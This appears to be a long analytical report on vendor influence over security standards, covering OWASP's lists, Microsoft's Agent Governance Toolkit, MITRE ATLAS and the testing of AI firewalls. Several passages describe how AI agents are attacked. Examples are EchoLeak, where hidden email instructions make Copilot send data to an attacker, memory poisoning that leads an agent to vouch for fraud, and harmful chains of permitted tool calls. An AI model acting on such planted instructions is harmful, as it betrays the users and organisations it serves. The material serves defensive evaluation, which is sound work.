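OWASP had already learned how a vendor could use its name in marketing. The OWASP Benchmark is a free test for comparing tools that find vulnerabilities in software. In September 2015 Contrast Security, which sells such a tool, publicised results from the test. *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance*, published by Contrast, gave the company's product an accuracy score of 92 percent, compared with 33 percent for the best commercial tool that examined source code and 17 percent for the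 best commercial tool that probed a running application from outside. *Cyber Security Benchmark Highlights Legacy Product Failures*, also from Contrast, presented the company's score as the "one significant exception" to high failure rates. The release also quoted a Homeland Security official on the value of the Benchmark, which put the government's name as well as OWASP's beside Contrast's figures.

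Members of OWASP's board met the Benchmark's leaders and representatives of the vendor in October and objected to the marketing. In December they moved the Benchmark back to "Incubator" status, where it would stay until it had several community supporters and was independent of vendors. OWASP's executive director, Paul Ritchie, did not name the vendor in his statement (OWASP, 2016), but Contrast's releases show that it was almost certainly Contrast. He said the board was "not comfortable" with the use of an early-stage, technically limited project to promote a tool. The board still thought the Benchmark worth developing, and Ritchie did not say that the scores were false.

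The board extended the requirement for vendor independence to every OWASP project and planned an overhaul of the brand guidelines. This probably changed little for Contrast Security, which invites readers on an undated page to "see why Contrast scored a 100%" on the Benchmark. The higher score suggests that the page is newer than the 2015 releases. The board could demote the Benchmark, but companies could still use it for free and report the results.

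### The rejected Top 10 of 2017

A larger dispute followed over the web Top 10 itself. Jeff Williams, who had created the list and was still its coauthor, was also Contrast's chief technology officer. Dave Wichers, the project lead, worked for Aspect Security, a consultancy and a customer of Contrast. The 2017 draft of *OWASP Top 10* (Williams and Wichers, 2017) proposed a new seventh entry, A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection". It argued that most applications could not detect, respond to or block attacks. Contrast and Aspect supplied two of the 11 large datasets behind the draft.

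Most entries on the list described flaws that developers could find and fix, such as SQL injection, but A7 described a missing defence. The draft suggested filling the gap with web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a site; runtime application self-protection (RASP), which works from inside the application; or OWASP's free AppSensor. In Contrast Security's *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams wrote that web application firewalls had been ineffective and that Contrast Protect, the company's RASP product, blocked attacks effectively. Nothing in the draft, which Williams co-wrote, indicated that he had such a low opinion of the firewalls it suggested.

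TechBeacon's *OWASP Top Ten update* quotes James Kettle of the testing company PortSwigger, who saw "a fair amount of evidence" of a cynical attempt to sell products. Mic Whitehorn-Gillam of the consultancy Secure Ideas found the allegation unsettling but the evidence insufficient. TechBeacon reports that Williams helped to create the entry with Wichers, but that does not show that Contrast asked for it. Waratek, another RASP vendor, opposed A7, arguing that the lack of a product was not a vulnerability and that even the appearance of a conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility. Waratek expected that it could benefit from A7, which gives its objection extra weight, although as a rival of Contrast it may have had other reasons to complain.

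In Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams defended the entry by arguing that more than 20 vendors sold RASP, that free tools could also detect attacks, and that Contrast gained far more from the list's older entries, such as SQL injection. Williams also pointed out that the draft was a proposal open to comment from anyone, and that very few people volunteered to do the work. These are fair points. Sellers of security tools benefit from almost any well-known list of security problems, so A7 was unusual mainly because its remedy was so close to one author's product.

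In May 2017 OWASP (2017) published a defence of the process by the staff member who oversaw its projects. The staff member had seen no violation of the rules and noted that every edition had perceived winners and losers among vendors. The lack of a violation may be the most worrying part of the story, since it means that someone writing an OWASP list could propose an entry and sell a remedy for it without breaking any rule.

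Participants at OWASP's summit rejected the draft in June. Williams and Wichers had already handed the project to Andrew van der Stock, who brought in three more leaders. In *OWASP Top 10 2017*, Johansson (2018) used van der Stock's material to summarize both the valid and invalid criticism. Critics had said that the draft's two new entries amounted to "failure to buy a tool", and that the vendor recommending them both set the standard and dominated the market for the tool.

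The new leaders changed how the list was made:

- **Leadership.** The summit's participants decided to ask the board to require two leaders from different firms for every flagship project, within six months. OWASP (2017) gave the reason as avoiding "perceptions of vendor lock-in, either real or perceived". The Top 10 adopted a rule of at least two unrelated leaders.
- **Selection.** Data would decide eight entries and a survey of practitioners the other two. More than 500 people answered the survey.
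- **Remedies.** OWASP (2017) set the aim that developers should be able to deal with every entry without paid tools or services.
- **Records.** The team put its data, analysis and discussion on GitHub, so that readers could see who had suggested a change and how the team had resolved it.

The final list did not include A7, but the survey's respondents chose "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring", which covers much of the same ground. An organisation that can't tell it is under attack has the problem Williams described. Van der Stock admitted that many people saw this as a missing control too, but kept it because the community had picked it. The idea behind A7 was therefore fairly reasonable, and it did better once people without a product to sell also supported it.

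### Does sponsorship work as an endorsement?

The strongest defence of the GenAI project is that a sponsor would find it hard to bend the list in its own favour. Anyone can join the work and object to a change. Sponsorship fees are small for a company the size of Palo Alto Networks, and the project has enough sponsors that it could probably do without any one of them. Incident records also made up a quarter of the score in the 2026 ranking. The events of 2017 support this defence, because outsiders read a public draft, saw the conflict of interest and got the entry removed before publication.

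But it helped that A7 appeared to favour one kind of product, because sellers of other products had a reason to object, and some did. If most AI security companies would gain from the same change to the LLM list, few of them would have a reason to complain. The GenAI project's sponsors are mostly companies of this kind. In the final web list of 2017, by contrast, OWASP thanked Autodesk, which makes design software and had much less to gain from any particular entry. Open participation therefore protects better against a single ambitious vendor than against assumptions shared across an industry.

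The open licence offers less protection against capture by sponsors than it seems to. If sponsors captured the list, critics could copy the text, remove the entry they objected to and publish a better version the same day, but they couldn't call it an OWASP list. Vendors cite the list largely because of that name, and few customers would care that a product covered all ten risks in an unofficial copy.

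Critics of sponsorship are right that buyers may think OWASP has examined sponsors' products, even if sponsors have no influence over the ranking. Open authorship does not correct that mistake. A badge on a vendor's home page shows that the vendor has a relationship with OWASP, and few buyers will look up the branding guidelines to find out what kind. Mindgard, a specialist in AI security, described a directory listing as an endorsement, so customers who know less about the field can hardly be expected to avoid doing the same.

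OWASP could fix much of this with little effort. It could add "OWASP has not tested this company's products" to every sponsor's badge and directory entry, publish the criteria for being listed, and bring back the old rule against claiming to cover a broad category on the basis of a narrow feature. The archived brand rules warned that supporters' logos implied no endorsement, but the warning was on OWASP's wiki, where visitors to a vendor's website would not have seen it.

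## How Microsoft adopted OWASP's Top 10 for AI agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate risk list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Four months later Microsoft released a free software package, the Agent Governance Toolkit, and announced that it addressed all ten risks. OWASP doesn't endorse products, so this claim was Microsoft's own. It is easier to check than most because the code is public and Microsoft has published several assessments of how the toolkit handles each risk. Some of these assessments are much less favourable than the announcement.

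### How OWASP made the list

OWASP's list for language models already included excessive agency, but *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that the project wanted to cover agent security in more depth. The three led the work within OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which had been publishing guidance on agents since February 2025. OWASP (2025) counted more than 100 contributors, while the leads write of "hundreds", perhaps because they counted people who only commented on drafts.

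An expert review board of eleven people also assessed the list. According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), its members included one person from NIST, two from the Alan Turing Institute in London and six from technology companies (two from Microsoft and one each from Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Oracle and Zenity). The team also consulted likely buyers of security products, such as Airbus, JPMorgan and the pest-control company Rentokil. These buyers have different concerns from security vendors, but an organisation that comments on a draft has less influence than one that leads the work.

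| Entry | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions redirect the agent's plans |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses tools it is allowed to use in harmful ways |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials that its task doesn't require |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, plugin or agent from outside is compromised |
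| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs code that serves an attacker |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts later decisions |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through a chain of agents |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts the agent and approves something harmful |
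| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or drifting agent acts outside its purpose |

The leads say these risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident for six of the ten. Their example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which was included even though two of the reviewers work at Microsoft. As Sotiropoulos describes the attack, someone sends a company an email with hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker. The evidence for some other entries is weaker. For cascading failures, Sotiropoulos offers a scenario in which one agent's false alarm leads others to shut down a network.

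OWASP's press release for the list included comments from vendors, and at least one was close to an advertisement. A director at the company Human said that its AgenticTrust product lets organisations "govern AI agents with confidence". The leads also announced an "Agentic Adoption Challenge" that would offer recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice. OWASP doesn't certify vendors or software, so it would need to explain what such a certificate meant.

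### What the toolkit does

Imran Siddique, the Microsoft engineer who created the toolkit, compares AI agents to programs sharing a computer. An operating system controls programs' access to files, memory and one another rather than relying on every program to behave well. In Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, Siddique proposes treating agents the same way.

If Pellory installed the toolkit, its model would still propose refunds. The toolkit would intercept each request before the refund tool ran, compare it with rules Pellory's developers had written, and allow or block it. Those rules would still apply if a persuasive email changed what the model proposed. This is very close to David C's advice to limit an agent's actions with ordinary code.

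Microsoft launched the toolkit as seven packages:

- **Agent OS** checks proposed actions against the rules.
- **Agent Mesh** gives agents cryptographic identities and scores their trustworthiness from 0 to 1,000.
- **Agent Runtime** restricts what agents can reach and includes a kill switch.
- **Agent SRE** cuts off failing agents before they disrupt others. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering.)
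- **Agent Compliance** collects evidence for frameworks and regulations, including the OWASP list.
- **Agent Marketplace** verifies plugins.
- **Agent Lightning** enforces rules while developers train agents by rewarding good behaviour.

Microsoft's documentation page *OWASP COMPLIANCE*, last updated in March 2026, marks all ten risks "Covered" with a green tick. It also links part of the toolkit to the Agentic Trust Framework, published through the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft's reference architecture for the same project, *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, gives lower ratings. Microsoft labels this document an internal self-assessment and "NOT a validated certification or third-party audit".

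| Risk | Main feature in the announcement | What the reference architecture lists | Rating there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Classifier that judges intent | Filter for listed text patterns | Full |
| Tool misuse | Limits on tools and a gateway for tool calls | Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | Full |
| Identity abuse | Cryptographic identities and trust scores | Removal of personal data, permissions by role | Full |
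| Supply chain | Signed plugins | Fixed list of tools, no inventory of software components | Partial |
| Code execution | Privilege levels and resource limits | Code review tool that flags unsafe functions | Full |
| Memory poisoning | Majority vote among several models | Tamper-evident log, no isolation of memory | Partial |
| Inter-agent communication | Encryption | Identity check before a handover | Full |
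| Cascading failures | Circuit breakers that cut off failing agents | Circuit breakers and rate limits | Full |
| Human trust | Approval by one or more people | Log of actions, no approval step | Partial |
| Rogue agents | Isolation and a kill switch | Monitor that quarantines unusual agents | Full |

The reference architecture has an eleventh entry, "agent untraceability", which isn't on OWASP's published list. Microsoft gives itself a full score on that entry and reports a total of 8 out of 11. On OWASP's ten risks, it has seven full scores and three partial ones.

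In its announcement, Microsoft also calls the toolkit the first to address all ten risks with "deterministic, sub-millisecond policy enforcement". Deterministic means that the same request and rules always produce the same verdict. The description fits a list of allowed tools, but a vote among language models can give different verdicts on the same request, and human approval takes longer than a millisecond.

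### Tool misuse

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect them to databases and other services. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that MCP has no built-in step for checking rules before a tool runs. The toolkit adds one. Pellory could allow its agent to use only the order search and refund tools, and limit how often it uses them. If a hostile email then caused the model to try to delete the order database, the toolkit would block the request.

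This protection helps, but OWASP's entry is mainly about agents that misuse tools they are allowed to use. Sotiropoulos gives an example in which no single step breaks a rule. An attacker tricks an agent into treating valid records as old ones and deleting them, and the agent then uses its permitted email tool to send the affected data outside the company.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes almost the same weakness. An agent allowed to read a database and post to the messaging service Slack could publish the customer list, because the toolkit does not recognise harmful sequences of permitted actions. The toolkit can therefore miss the kind of attack that the list's co-lead uses to explain the risk, but Microsoft still rates its coverage as full.

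Developers can narrow the gap by capping the number of tool calls, blocking messages that contain personal data and restricting where an agent can send information. Microsoft has since added a more general remedy, the Agent Control Specification. With each request, the application can supply labels for the data involved and a history of the agent's actions. A rule might then forbid the agent from emailing confidential data to outsiders. According to the *Agent Control Specification*, the application has to track where data came from and supply the labels itself, so the agent could still email outsiders a customer list that has no label.

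The toolkit also gives no protection if developers switch it on without loading any rules. It then allows every action, and a dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits this finding to an outside security team at Periculo, and Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks everything developers have not expressly allowed.

Microsoft cites more than 9,500 automated tests as evidence that the toolkit works. It also gives a code sample in which an agent with read-only permission tries to delete a production database and fails. A comment in the sample reads "goal hijack prevented", but the toolkit prevents only the deletion, and the attacker may still control the agent's goals. Tests like these can show that the software enforces its rules, but not whether a typical customer's rules would stop an attacker. To test this, Microsoft could attack the same agent with and without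 the toolkit, include attacks that use only permitted tools, and publish both success rates.

### Misplaced trust

A rule can require a person to approve an invoice before an agent pays it, but it can't make that person check the invoice. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory. The agent then assures a finance worker that a fraudulent supplier payment meets company policy. The worker approves it, and the attacker gets the money even though the approval step worked as designed.

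Microsoft's compliance page answers this risk with approval workflows. The toolkit sorts actions by risk, asks a person to confirm the dangerous ones, requires several approvals for critical ones and cancels requests that wait too long. These steps help most when the approvers have their own information. If a convincing false summary fools one manager in three, two managers who investigate separately would both be fooled about one time in nine. If both only read the agent's summary, the second approval may add almost no protection.

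It isn't clear how much of the approval workflow the toolkit includes. Microsoft's compliance page names a source file for it, within an extension, but Microsoft writes in its reference architecture that no such workflow is built in and suggests adding one. The two pages may describe different versions, or Microsoft may not count an extension as built in. A buyer who needs the feature should try it before relying on it. Instead of the workflow, the reference architecture offers a tamper-evident log, which would help Pellory investigate a fraudulent refund after paying it.

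Microsoft made more modest claims in a text drafted for OWASP, where the risks have older names. It presents the toolkit as supporting material and does not claim that one product "solves" the list. For the related risk that human checkers drop out of the process, Microsoft claims only partial coverage, because an organisation still has to decide who has authority to approve what.

None of Microsoft's evidence for this risk concerns how people behave. Researchers could usefully ask finance staff to review a mix of honest and fraudulent requests and count how many fraudulent ones they approve. They could also test whether the result depends on what the screen shows. Pellory, for example, might do better to show a shop manager the courier's tracking record than the agent's assurance that the customer has returned the goods.

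### Outside assessments

Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a technology assessment, rates the toolkit "Assess", meaning it deserves a limited trial but not yet a commitment. Rubinlake found no cited production deployments. It also notes that one person does most of the development, and that version 4.0 reorganised 45 Python packages into five, so early users should expect to rewrite some of their code.

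Rubinlake worked from published documents and other people's reviews. One reviewer had examined the code and published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit, but considered its architecture sound in theory. Rubinlake advises companies to try the toolkit on one unimportant agent and to assume that the bypasses work until they have checked their own version. It also warns that changing a rule means editing a file, running tests and redeploying the software, so lawyers and compliance staff depend on engineers. Press coverage adds little, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* repeats the OWASP mapping without testing it.

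Microsoft's own limitations page undermines two more of the toolkit's "Full" ratings. The toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, which is how most goal hijacking starts. It also doesn't track which passwords and access tokens an agent still holds from earlier tasks, although leftover and inherited credentials are central to OWASP's entry on identity abuse. Microsoft recommends combining the toolkit with filters on the model, checks in the application and isolation of the underlying computers.

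Microsoft deserves credit for publishing this and for naming several of the outsiders who found the problems. It even discloses in the reference architecture that two incidents came from placeholder code that approved every identity check. But buyers are likely to see the ten green ticks first. A note below the table on the compliance page refers them to the limitations page.

### What "10 of 10" can mean

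The toolkit's one-line description on the code-sharing site GitHub, which Beam's *microsoft/agent-governance-toolkit* reproduces, includes the phrase "Covers 10/10 OWASP Agentic Top 10". The "10/10" means only that Microsoft has named at least one relevant feature for each of the ten risks. It is not a test score, because OWASP's list includes no test.

A product that stopped 1 percent of the attacks in each category could advertise that it covers all 10 risks, while a rival that stopped 99 percent in nine categories and none in the tenth could advertise only nine. Buyers who compare vendors by the number of risks covered may therefore choose the worse product, and vendors have a reason to add a weak feature for every risk before improving any of them.

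Microsoft's claim is true in the loosest sense, since the toolkit has something relevant to each of the ten risks. But Microsoft's own reference architecture rates its coverage of three as partial, so the claim can't mean that the toolkit fully addresses all ten. OWASP's archived rule against broad claims for narrow features would probably have ruled out the green tick for human trust.

Other vendors use vaguer language. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* recommends four steps and says their capabilities "align directly" with the list. The first two, gaining visibility of a company's agents and keeping an inventory of them, are sensible, but neither stops an attack by itself.

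Microsoft's mapping is most useful as an index. An engineer worried about forged messages between agents can find the relevant part of the toolkit in seconds, and often the exact source file. Checking every risk on the list can also reveal gaps, as it did for memory and the supply chain. But a buyer would learn more from a narrower claim than from the count. Microsoft could say, for example, that a particular version in strict mode, with a published set of rules, blocked a stated share of a published set of attacks.

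### The Copilot Studio guide

Microsoft has applied the same OWASP list to Copilot Studio, its commercial service for building agents, and Agent 365, which companies use to manage them. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* is more cautious than the toolkit's announcement. It describes "examples of practical mitigations" and controls that help reduce a risk, without claiming to cover all ten. It matches features to nine of the risks and mentions none for memory and context poisoning, although it links to a separate chart for all ten.

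The toolkit and the Copilot Studio article also offer different kinds of features for the same risk. For insecure communication between agents, the toolkit offers encryption and identity checks, while the article mentions the ability to disable or restrict an agent. Encryption can prevent a forged message, but disabling an agent only helps after someone notices a problem. For misplaced trust, the toolkit's main feature is human approval, and the article's is a set of controls against data leaks.

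These differences arise partly because the toolkit is a code library and Copilot Studio is a service that Microsoft runs. For the toolkit, "covers" means that a developer could build a defence with it, but it gives no protection until the developer installs it and writes good rules. Some of Copilot Studio's limits apply from the start, such as preventing an agent from changing its own logic unless someone republishes it. Copilot Studio customers get more protection without effort, but they can't inspect the service as they can the toolkit's public code. A toolkit user should therefore check the rules, and a Copilot Studio customer should ask for settings and test results.

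The article also mentions that two members of Microsoft's AI Red Team served on OWASP's review board. This is good evidence that Microsoft understands the list, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft's products work, because the board reviewed only OWASP's document.

### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard, launched on 27 May 2026, specifies where in a program to put safeguards, which risk lists leave open. A platform that follows it pauses an agent at set points, called hooks, such as when the agent receives input, calls a tool or stores a memory. A separate program, the "Guardian Agent", examines the proposed action and allows, denies or modifies it. If Pellory's agent proposed a £900 refund, the guardian could refuse it or reduce it to £200.

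The standard also defines a common format for recording what agents do and a live inventory of their models, tools and data sources. In principle, Pellory could buy its agent from one company and its guardian from another. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, one of the founding contributors, explains that the standard has a small compulsory core and optional additions, so a product that "supports" the standard may support only the core.

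Michael Bargury co-created the standard and coordinated it with Rock Lambros. Both worked for the security company Zenity, which was also the press contact for the launch. Both already had roles at OWASP, Lambros as co-lead of the 2026 list for language models and Bargury as a member of the review board for the agent list. The launch announcement said that no single company owned or controlled the specification. The specification's open licence supports the claim about ownership, but the claim about control is weaker because both coordinators worked for Zenity.

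In September, OWASP announced that its GenAI Security Project had received the standard as a donation. The OWASP name may make Zenity's competitors more willing to adopt the standard and contribute to it, though it doesn't improve the design. Zenity benefits too, since it can now truthfully say its staff helped create an OWASP standard.

OWASP did not say in the announcement who had reviewed the standard or who would approve future changes. If Bargury and Lambros still run the standard alone, it lacks the leaders from different firms that participants at OWASP's 2017 summit wanted for flagship projects. Appointing a lead from a competitor or a large customer would be an easy way to show that control had moved along with the name.

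The Agent Control Standard could eventually support better claims than a risk list can, because conformance has a definite meaning: a tester can check whether a platform consults the guardian before every tool call and follows a refusal. However, a platform could conform fully even if its guardian had terrible rules. The standard is also at an early stage. It launched as version 0.1.0, and an early roadmap left a working agent that could handle "deny" and "modify" until version 3.

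Microsoft also hopes to hand its toolkit to a foundation and has discussed this with people at OWASP. Rubinlake reports that the move has not yet happened. If OWASP did take on the toolkit, an OWASP project would be claiming to cover an OWASP list, and buyers could reasonably see that as an official endorsement.

The Agent Control Specification that Microsoft added to its toolkit is separate from OWASP's Agent Control Standard. The two are easy to confuse because both are abbreviated ACS and both define points at which to check an agent's actions. Microsoft's specification has eight such points and also allows for issuing warnings or referring a decision to a person. A vendor that advertises "ACS support" needs to say which one it means.

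## MITRE ATLAS and independent tests of security products

Each technique in MITRE ATLAS is a specific way to attack an AI system, so a vendor can map its product to ATLAS far more precisely than to the ten broad risks on an OWASP list. Someone still has to attack the product to find out whether it stops those techniques, and a few laboratories have begun to plan or run such tests.

### What the catalogue contains

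ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic and technique. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. When a stranger plants an instruction in an email to Pellory's refund agent, the technique is prompt injection, and it may serve the tactic of initial access, defence evasion or both. The catalogue also has sub-techniques, mitigations (general advice on defence) and case studies.

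According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors from industry and universities. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. The October 2021 release (MITRE ATLAS, 2021) took 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, so security teams that already used ATT&CK had little new vocabulary to learn.

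The later figures in this table come from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), from the reference page *MITRE Corporation* and from the training organisation EC-Council.

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| Early 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
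| August 2026 | 16 | 170, probably with sub-techniques | | 35 | 57 |

If the figure of 170 includes sub-techniques, a product that covered every ATLAS entry in September 2025 would have covered only about two-thirds of the entries listed 11 months later. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a vendor's ATLAS mapping needs a version number even more than a mapping to an OWASP list does.

### How an attack becomes an entry

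Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study for ATLAS. Much of the recent work has come through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024 for its member companies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 of them. Some, such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Microsoft, sell security products. Five are banks, and another is the hospital company HCA Healthcare, so buyers of these products play a larger part here than among OWASP's sponsors. The project's latest phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

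CyberDefenders reports that published research or a documented incident supports every ATLAS technique. These are very different kinds of evidence. Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled each technique by "maturity", and users can filter the catalogue by these labels. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A vendor that advertises how many techniques its product detects should ideally give a separate figure for each maturity level, because a product could detect many laboratory attacks and miss the few that criminals use.

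Cunningham and Dotter explain how people can submit entries more easily, but not who at MITRE accepts or rejects them. This matters when the person proposing an entry sells a product that detects the technique it describes. For the September 2025 update, MITRE and Zenity, Michael Bargury's agent security company, developed entries on techniques for attacking AI agents. Zenity's researchers contributed again in January 2026.

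Zenity gains publicity from this, and its sales staff can point to entries in a respected catalogue that match what the company sells. A contributor could also improve its score without improving its product. Suppose a catalogue has 100 techniques, of which one company detects 60 and its rival detects 65. The first company then contributes ten techniques that it already detects, and the rival detects two of them. The first company now covers 70 of the 110 techniques (64 percent), and the rival covers 67 (61 percent).

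There is no sign that Zenity chose its techniques for this reason. A company that studies attacks on agents full time is likely to find new ones before anyone else, and once they are in ATLAS, its competitors can build detectors for them too. MITRE would lose valuable contributions if it turned such companies away. It could instead name the contributor on each entry and ask someone from a competitor or a bank to review it.

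MITRE's February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, concerned a software vulnerability that already had a number in the public databases. According to *MITRE Corporation*, the investigation led to seven new techniques and a case study, AML.CS0050, in the catalogue. If Pellory then built a detector for one of the seven, it could print that technique's number in its documentation. Customers would know which attack Pellory meant, but not how often the detector worked or whether Pellory had done anything about the other six.

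As with OWASP's lists, vendors can use the text of ATLAS more freely than its name. MITRE publishes ATLAS as open data but treats the name as a trademark, so Pellory could reuse the entries but could not suggest that MITRE had approved its agent.

MITRE has also started to turn ATLAS entries into attacks that people can run. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for imitating attackers, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. They also describe plans to release the code. A customer could use such playbooks to check a vendor's ATLAS mapping independently.

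### MITRE's tests of conventional security products

MITRE has done this before with ATT&CK, running the ATT&CK Evaluations since 2019. In these tests, it imitates the methods of real groups of attackers and records how the products of volunteering vendors respond. Most are endpoint detection and response products, which look for attacks on laptops and servers. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that other tests at the time each had their own scoring and gave inconsistent results.

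MITRE publishes detailed results and does not rank the vendors. This is sensible, since customers want different things, but it lets each vendor publicize the measure on which it did best. One vendor could truthfully claim to have come first because its product detected every step of an attack, even if it also produced far too many alerts. Another could say the same because its product raised the fewest false alarms, even if it missed a few steps, and a third because its product was the fastest.

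Viscusi's *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reported that SentinelOne had detected all 80 simulated attacks in the 2024 round and raised 88 percent fewer alerts than the other vendors. Palo Alto Networks claimed 100 percent "technique-level detections" for the same round and the one before, and Microsoft also advertised its result. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told readers not to trust claims of 100 percent. SecurityWeek quotes Mellen's view that vendors making such claims are probably showing only part of their results, using settings that are unrealistic for a company, or treating the exercise as a competition when they should be learning from it.

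All three vendors withdrew from the 2025 round, Microsoft in June and the other two on the same day in September. Each said it wanted to concentrate on other work: Microsoft on its internal security programme and new products, SentinelOne (2025) on product and engineering, and Palo Alto Networks on innovations for its customers.

Clancy accepted that taking part requires a lot of staff time from vendors. He added that MITRE makes the test harder every year and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". MITRE had also stopped holding a forum where vendors helped to set the test's objectives, which Clancy promised to bring back for 2026. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, was harsher, saying the evaluations had turned into "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily to win publicity. CrowdStrike skipped the 2024 round and took part in 2025.

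The cost is probably a real reason, but the vendors' earlier success may have mattered too. A company that has already advertised a 100 percent result can't improve on it and risks an embarrassing drop in a harder test. The 2025 round was the first to include attacks on cloud systems. However, most of the decline in participation came before the three withdrew. Techzine counts 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

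SC Media reports that MITRE imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-backed group Mustang Panda in its 2025 tests, and published the results that December. The results can help someone choose among the 11 products, but they are a poor guide to the whole market because vendors that expect to do badly have the most reason not to take part.

### SecureIQLab's test for AI firewalls

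An AI firewall is a program that inspects a language model's inputs and outputs and blocks any that look dangerous. Vendors often describe these products by reference to the OWASP list. Radware, for example, says its LLM Firewall is "designed to address" the 2025 edition, which is a statement of what its engineers intended.

SecureIQLab, a commercial testing laboratory in Texas, published a plan in March 2026 to measure what such products do. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) has 32 scenarios:

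- **Input (8 scenarios).** These include direct and hidden prompt injection, personal data in prompts, and floods of requests.
- **Output (13).** The firewall should stop the model from leaking secrets, passing harmful code to other software or inventing academic references.
- **Retrieval (3).** The laboratory plants hostile or false text in documents that the model looks up.
- **False alarms (8).** The firewall should let harmless requests through, such as a security training text that discusses prompt injection.

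The laboratory runs each scenario several times and uses the vendor's recommended default settings. Using these settings addresses one of Mellen's complaints about the ATT&CK Evaluations, since a vendor can't switch on unrealistic protections just for the test.

A firewall scores 100 percent for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75 percent for one it blocks without logging, 25 percent for one it only logs, and zero for one it neither blocks nor logs. SecureIQLab (2026) defends the penalty for silent blocking by arguing that security staff can't investigate an attack they don't know about. That is reasonable, but it means that firewalls that block different numbers of attacks can get the same total score. Suppose for simplicity that the 24 attack scenarios count equally. A firewall that silently blocks all 24 attacks scores 75 percent, and so does one that logs all 24 but blocks only 16.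 Pellory would much prefer the first, because its agent pays out money immediately.

The plan links each scenario to the OWASP list and to ATLAS, but it covers less of ATLAS than the phrase "ATLAS-aligned" suggests. Even if each of the 24 attack scenarios matched a different ATLAS entry, they would cover only about 14 percent of the 170 entries. Some of the OWASP links are also wrong. SecureIQLab bases the test on the 2025 list but labels two of the eight input scenarios with risks from the 2023 edition. For example, it labels a flood of requests "LLM04: Model Denial of Service", but LLM04 in the 2025 edition is data and model poisoning. These errors don't affect the measurements, but they show how easily even people with no product to sell can get mappings wrong.

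For a company like Pellory, the test's scope is a bigger limitation. SecureIQLab excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. The test has one scenario on excessive agency, in which a manipulated model tries to make a plugin do something unsafe. Pellory couldn't tell from a firewall's high score whether its own agent can pay a £5,000 refund.

SecureIQLab named 18 candidate products for its test, from companies including Cloudflare, F5, Google, Palo Alto Networks, Pillar Security and Radware. It planned to start attacking them on 18 May and publish the results on 20 July, before the Black Hat security conference in August. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) keeps an entry for the test, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), which still listed no tested products in early June. If the results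 have come out since then, they have attracted little notice. Because the list only names candidates, a vendor can't cite it as evidence that its product was tested or did well.

### Scores from related tests

SecureIQLab did publish results in August for a different kind of product, firewalls that protect websites and APIs. It sent the same 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests to each of 12 products. The test included attacks on language models for the first time in this series. Nine products scored 100 percent against prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35 percent.

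The nine perfect scores mean that nine products blocked every prompt injection SecureIQLab tried, which doesn't refute David C's doubts about preventing prompt injection. SecureIQLab's announcement doesn't include the number of injections, which matters a lot. If a product blocks all of 50 randomly chosen attacks, the true success rate of such attacks could still be nearly 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Real attackers may succeed more often than a random sample would suggest, because they keep changing an attack until it works.

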